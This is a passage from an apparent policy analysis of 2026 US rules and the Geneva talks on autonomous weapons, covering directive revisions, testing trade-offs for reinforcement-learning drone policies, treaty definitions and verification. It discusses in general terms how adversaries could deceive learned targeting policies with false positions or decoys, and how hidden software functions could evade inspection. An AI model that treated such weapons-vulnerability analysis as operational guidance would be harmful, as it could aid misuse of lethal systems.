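This suits conventional software better than a neural network. A drone with five modes (transit, search, track, attack and return) can switch between them in 20 ways, and engineers can list and test them all. A policy that turns observations directly into commands has no such list. Engineers can create one by placing the learned policy inside conventional software that controls the modes. Retraining could then change how the drone searches, but not whether it may go from searching to attacking without an operator's approval.

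The Department of Defense also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The directive therefore favours quick retraining as long as testing keeps up, but testing a neural network that quickly is difficult.

A policy that learns during a mission is harder to fit into these rules, because its weights change before anyone can test the result. The directive has no specific rule for this. Developers could ask officials to approve the learning process itself, which would require testing how it performs when an opponent feeds it misleading data. They could also let the drone record its experience in flight, retrain the policy on the ground and test it before the next mission. That fits the directive much better, but the drone could not learn to counter a new jammer during the mission in which it first encountered it.

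### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. No revised text is public, but the Pentagon may have completed a revision without releasing it, so the 2023 rules may have changed.

Both sides can find support in the memorandum. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires rigorous testing, requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable. It does not specify which of the directive's requirements are unnecessary barriers.

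Two of its definitions would be difficult for a drone with a learned policy to meet if the revised directive adopted them. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", where policies trained by RL often perform worst. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which an operator who has lost contact with the drone cannot do. Run-time assurance might satisfy part of this definition, but not all of it.

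Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the deadline a week later. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. The United States could lose access to those bases after such an attack, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk.

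His argument is technically plausible. False satellite positions defeated several learned policies in the deconfliction studies, and an adversary can send them without breaking into a drone's software. However, the letter gives no example of an adversary attempting this, and Gallego was objecting to changes that nobody had yet published. His argument is a good reason to test for deliberate manipulation, but it is not evidence that the revision would weaken those tests.

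### The revised targeting doctrine

According to a 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon had already revised its doctrine for choosing targets. It made the revision in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

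The doctrine's chapter about the future neither overrides the directive nor authorises a weapon. The document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. It matters because it treats software starting an engagement as normal. Planners who expect this will ask for weapons that can do it, and those weapons will then come up for senior review.

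A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This assurance is stronger than the directive, which lets officials approve autonomous weapons. The department can therefore change the current practice the official described without breaking its own rules.

### What Congress has proposed

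The directive is an internal policy that the department can rewrite, but members of Congress have proposed putting parts of it into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. The draft would make the existing reviews a legal requirement and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also forbid using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

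Under the draft, human judgement would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its operation, and that the weapon have a fail-safe that enables manual control. A jammed drone cannot return to manual control, so the rule's practical effect would depend on whether a drone that breaks off an attack by itself satisfies it. The draft would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection. For a neural network, the logic would be much harder to supply than the data.

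The Senate committee's draft generally supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to make full use of them. The House committee's version would have the Pentagon update the directive but leave more of the detail up to it. Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate draft would become law.

The midterm elections may help its supporters. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January. The president could still veto the legislation.

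### Faster reviews for counter-drone systems

Hegseth has moved more quickly on counter-drone defences, which often include jammers. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo he signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can give temporary approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

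Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using a system. A corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction also changed how completed legal reviews reach the department's lawyers.

This is reasonable for a jammer with a fixed set of responses. If one service has tested it thoroughly, another gains little by repeating the tests while drones fly over its bases. Recording the downsides of a refusal also corrects a bias, because an official who approves a faulty system is likely to face more blame than one who delays a useful system.

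The directive probably exempts adaptive jammers from senior review, which leaves ordinary safety and legal reviews as the main checks, and the memo shortens those reviews. Whether retraining counts as a material change then becomes as important as the meaning of "substantially" in the directive. The memo also requires officials to use approvals that other services have already given for the same configuration, but jammers that keep learning in use may soon have different configurations.

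### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new four-star command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Project Agincourt is the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at an initial level by 1 October 2027. The president can create a command under existing law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation, according to National Law Review's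 *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes congressional support for the command in the annual defence bill as doubtful in early December.

The directive applies whichever organisation buys a weapon, so it would cover the command's purchases too. The command could still affect how independent the testing is. National Law Review reports that the Pentagon office behind the project will try out a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. A similar command in the Senate committee's draft would have its own authority over operational tests. Putting developers, testers and operators together should help them find and correct faults sooner, but people whose success depends on fielding drones would also help decide whether the drones are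 ready.

### How long to test

The case for speed is strongest for systems that face jamming, because an old version can stop working when the opponent changes its equipment. Delay then leaves troops with drones that miss their targets or defences that let attackers through. CSIS argues more broadly that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", and that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine, which the United States cannot match by deliberating. Part of its evidence is uncertain, because it says Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems after stating that nobody has yet fielded a completely autonomous drone. The argument about learning does not depend on that claim, since semi-autonomous drones also produce useful combat data.

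The case for slower testing is that a fault in a learned policy is present in every drone that carries it, whereas a pilot's mistake usually affects one aircraft. An opponent who discovers the fault can trigger it deliberately, so a problem that occurs in 1 percent of ordinary flights might occur in most flights over a particular front. Developers can replace a bad update within a week, but by then it may have caused a strike on friendly troops.

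To see the trade-off, suppose the opponent changes its jamming every four weeks, developers can retrain the drone immediately, and testers can run 100 independent missions a week. One version has a dangerous fault that appears in 1 percent of missions.

| Time spent testing | Test missions | Chance that no test reveals the fault | Time in use before the jamming changes again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100 | 37% | 3 weeks |
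| 2 weeks | 200 | 13% | 2 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 300 | 5% | 1 week |

With one week of testing, the drone is up to date for most of the month, but more than a third of such faults get through. Three weeks of testing catches nearly all of them but leaves the drone out of date for three-quarters of the time. The right choice depends on how serious the fault is. A week may be enough for an unarmed scout that might get lost, while a drone that might attack its own side justifies the longer test.

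Running 300 missions a week would give testers both speed and test data. The directive encourages this by calling for automated tools and simulation wherever feasible, and White House policy under NSPM-11 includes a test range for AI, if funds are available. Some of the extra missions must be real flights because of the simulation-to-reality gap. CSIS also wants the military to gain experience in its own exercises, under conditions it controls. These exercises would provide speed and test data, and testing could still be finished before a weapon enters combat.

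However, resources for testing appear to be shrinking. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the proposed budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also describes the auditors' survey of officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

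Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. For an autonomous weapon, though, the directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding. Monitoring matters more for a drone with learned behavior than for most equipment, because a change in how the drone behaves in combat may be the first sign that an opponent has found a weakness.

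## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The US directive binds only American forces. For more than a decade, states have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to develop an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding.

The 1980 convention prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

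The talks have 128 parties, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This rule gives major military powers a reason to stay in the talks, because other states can't outvote them. But a state content with existing law has little reason to compromise, since delay leaves that law in place. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, finds that several great powers consistently oppose new rules while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence. Together, these behaviors hinder the exchange of concessions that consensus rules normally encourage.

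States can also block progress through procedure. In 2023 Russia objected to observers at the annual meeting, and the meeting took place entirely in informal mode, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

### The November 2026 conference

A Group of Governmental Experts has met on autonomous weapons since 2017. Its latest task was to agree on elements of a possible instrument without deciding its legal status, and the group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what to do with those elements.

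Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to complete the negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Reuters.

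Talks continued into the early hours of 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate". The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

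Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The experts now have to draft an instrument, but any state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

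The ICRC also pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, Anews reports. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state could block negotiations there. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the powers that opposed the plan in Geneva could stay out.

### Which weapons the draft covers

The expert group's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The description does not mention learning. Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun in service since 1980, already searches for, tracks and engages targets without operator input during the engagement (Sari, 2026).

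The group later revised the draft. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day of talks, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. Under the US directive, developers' intent matters. A drone that could complete an attack alone, but whose developers intend an operator to approve every strike, might count as semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the group's definition.

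The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A drone that may attack any tank it finds would be covered, but terminal guidance to a vehicle the pilot has selected probably would not be.

### Limits that work without a radio link

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One way to provide this is to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Such limits do not require a person to approve each shot, and a drone can apply them after losing its link to the operator, though some are easier to enforce than others.

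| Limit | What the drone needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A clock | False satellite signals can alter the time if the clock relies on them |
| Area | Its correct position | A false position moves the boundary |
| Number of engagements | A counter | Even a single permitted attack can hit the wrong target |
| Types of target | Reliable recognition | Decoys and lookalikes can deceive it |

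A short time limit can partly make up for an unreliable position. A drone with a maximum ground speed of 100 kilometres an hour can travel at most 5 kilometres in three minutes, whatever position its receiver reports. In 30 minutes it can travel 50 kilometres, which makes the area it could reach 100 times as large.

The draft also says that states should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" fit a mechanism such as self-deactivation. A timer could therefore satisfy this clause even if jamming prevented anyone from calling off the attack.

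The adopted elements may be less detailed. Panama's delegate regretted that the report left out some guidance on applying human control in practice, according to the automatic transcript of a September meeting, which the United Nations published as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Could a frozen policy be predictable enough?

The December draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A July 2026 draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the chair telling delegates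 that he had added explanations of the terms in September. He later summarised the adopted text as requiring that a weapon's use and anticipated effects can be understood, which may be a weaker test.

The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. A frozen policy has some of that predictability, because it responds the same way to the same observations, apart from small differences between processors. But the operator does not know exactly what the drone will observe, and an opponent can change what it observes, so the policy's effects can still be unpredictable.

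Testing can show where a frozen policy is reliable enough to use. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle in 1 percent of engagements in open desert and 20 percent near towns. If 90 percent of the tests took place in the desert and the rest near towns, the overall error rate would be 2.9 percent. A commander who relied on that average would badly underestimate the danger near towns. With both figures, the commander could restrict the drone to the desert.

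A frozen policy could probably satisfy the requirement under such restrictions if the tests included an opponent trying to deceive it, but freezing the policy would not be enough on its own.

Freezing the network also makes its decisions easier to trace, since investigators can run recorded images through the same network and reproduce a decision. Reproducing a decision would not explain why the network selected one target over another. An explosive drone may destroy its own recording, and jamming can stop it from sending a copy before it detonates.

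### Could a policy that learns in use comply?

Under one clause of the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would still allow some learning in flight. A weapon could learn to handle wind and fly faster, as the Zurich quadrotor did, while separate software kept its permitted area, duration and targets fixed.

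Learning to recognise targets is harder to reconcile with the clause. Suppose the mission allows attacks on tanks, and the drone attacks any object its network scores above 0.9 as a tank. During the mission, retraining raises the score of a type of lorry from 0.6 to 0.92. The drone will now attack lorries of that type, although the written parameter is still "tanks".

Even learned flight skills can change an attack's effects, for example by letting a drone reach places it could not reach in testing. Developers would need to show that the effects stay within known limits whatever the policy learns. Run-time assurance can help enforce limits on altitude or area, but it cannot help ensure that a target is lawful. The predictability requirement would therefore be hard to meet with a policy that learns target selection in use, though a policy that learns only flight control might meet it.

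The adopted report may not contain the whole clause. In September, France's delegate said the subjects missing from the report included legal reviews of modified systems, technical details of testing, and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. The US delegate also said that the group had not settled when and how to review modifications. However, some related wording may remain, because on the last day Türkiye referred to a paragraph that it read as allowing autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised. These gaps would leave each state to decide much of how it treats retrained weapons.

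### Navigation and jamming outside the definition

A learned policy that only navigates does not identify, select or engage a target. An unarmed scout drone using such a policy would fall outside the definition, and a strike drone whose operator has chosen the target probably would too. Türkiye also said it understood the text to allow autonomous navigation and self-protection. But if the policy is part of an autonomous weapon, the rules on area and effects apply to the whole weapon, so a navigation fault could cause a violation.

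An adaptive jammer may identify an emitter, select it and act against it, but it is unclear whether this counts as engaging a target with a weapon. The December draft covers lethal autonomous weapons even when they only injure people or damage objects. Jamming usually does neither, so a standalone jammer would probably fall outside a treaty on lethal systems.

Both technologies can nevertheless make an attack possible without a radio link. Learned navigation could take a drone to a target its operator selected before launch, and a jammer that chooses its own responses could disrupt the radar protecting that target. Terminal guidance, which the drones in Ukraine already use without RL, could then complete the attack. Because a person chose the target, the mission might never involve a lethal autonomous weapon as defined, even though nobody can stop it after the link fails.

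A narrow rule could address lost links by requiring any armed drone to abandon an attack if the operator's approval has expired. Extending the treaty to all navigation and jamming would be too broad, because it would also cover rescue drones and radios that protect aircraft.

### Is existing law enough?

Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. In September, Russia's delegate said that this law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that there was no convincing case for additional restrictions. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India's delegate warned against stigmatising new technology and noted that states face different security conditions. Türkiye opposed using the expert group's work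 as a step towards a binding instrument.

The argument that existing law is enough has some merit because much of the draft restates that law. Using a weapon that cannot comply with it is already unlawful. Greater accuracy could also spare civilians, though Russia's statement included no test results to support its claim.

Austria's delegate argued that relying on national interpretations would undermine the law. If two states tested the same reinforcement learning policy and found that it attacked the wrong object in 2 percent of engagements, one could approve it and the other reject it, and both could claim to comply with the law. New law could set a common standard, but the December draft does not give an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of tests either.

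The ICRC proposes going further than the draft. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus may be a lawful target while it is carrying soldiers but not afterwards, and an image of it may not show the difference. The restriction would therefore exclude many of the targets that learned recognition is least able to classify.

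The ban on targeting people has a similar advantage, because it is much simpler to decide whether a policy's target profile represents a person than whether the policy is predictable enough, which is a matter of degree. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could target people in realistic combat without a significant risk of attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. These two rules are the strongest case for new law, because they would restrict weapons in ways that existing law does not, without first requiring agreement on how predictable a neural network must be. States that want to use such weapons against infantry or improvised military vehicles would see those restrictions as a reason to refuse.

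### Verifying a limit written in software

Inspectors who can count drones still cannot tell from the outside whether one needs human approval to fire, because two identical aircraft may run different software. A software update can also remove the approval requirement in minutes. Defining these weapons by capability makes verification even harder, because the forbidden function may be present but switched off.

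Testing would catch obvious violations but could easily miss a hidden function. If one situation in a million activates it, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors could examine the code and training data instead, but Türkiye has said that the text should not require states to share either. States also have a security reason to refuse, since an opponent with a copy of the policy could practise deceiving it.

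A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could show whether a frozen policy had changed since its last inspection without revealing the file. It would not show that the policy was safe, or stop the owner from loading another one after the inspectors left. The fingerprint of a policy that learns in use would change with every update, so inspectors could not use it to tell permitted learning from a forbidden modification.

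A physical lock that prevents firing without an operator's approval would be easier to inspect, though the owner could later replace it. Jamming would also keep the weapon from firing if approval had to arrive by radio during the attack.

These difficulties are not a reason to prefer existing law to a treaty, because outsiders cannot easily check a state's own legal reviews either. Under both, much of the evidence would come from wreckage after an attack. Wreckage may prove little about who or what chose a target, as with the Russian drones found without parts for remote control.
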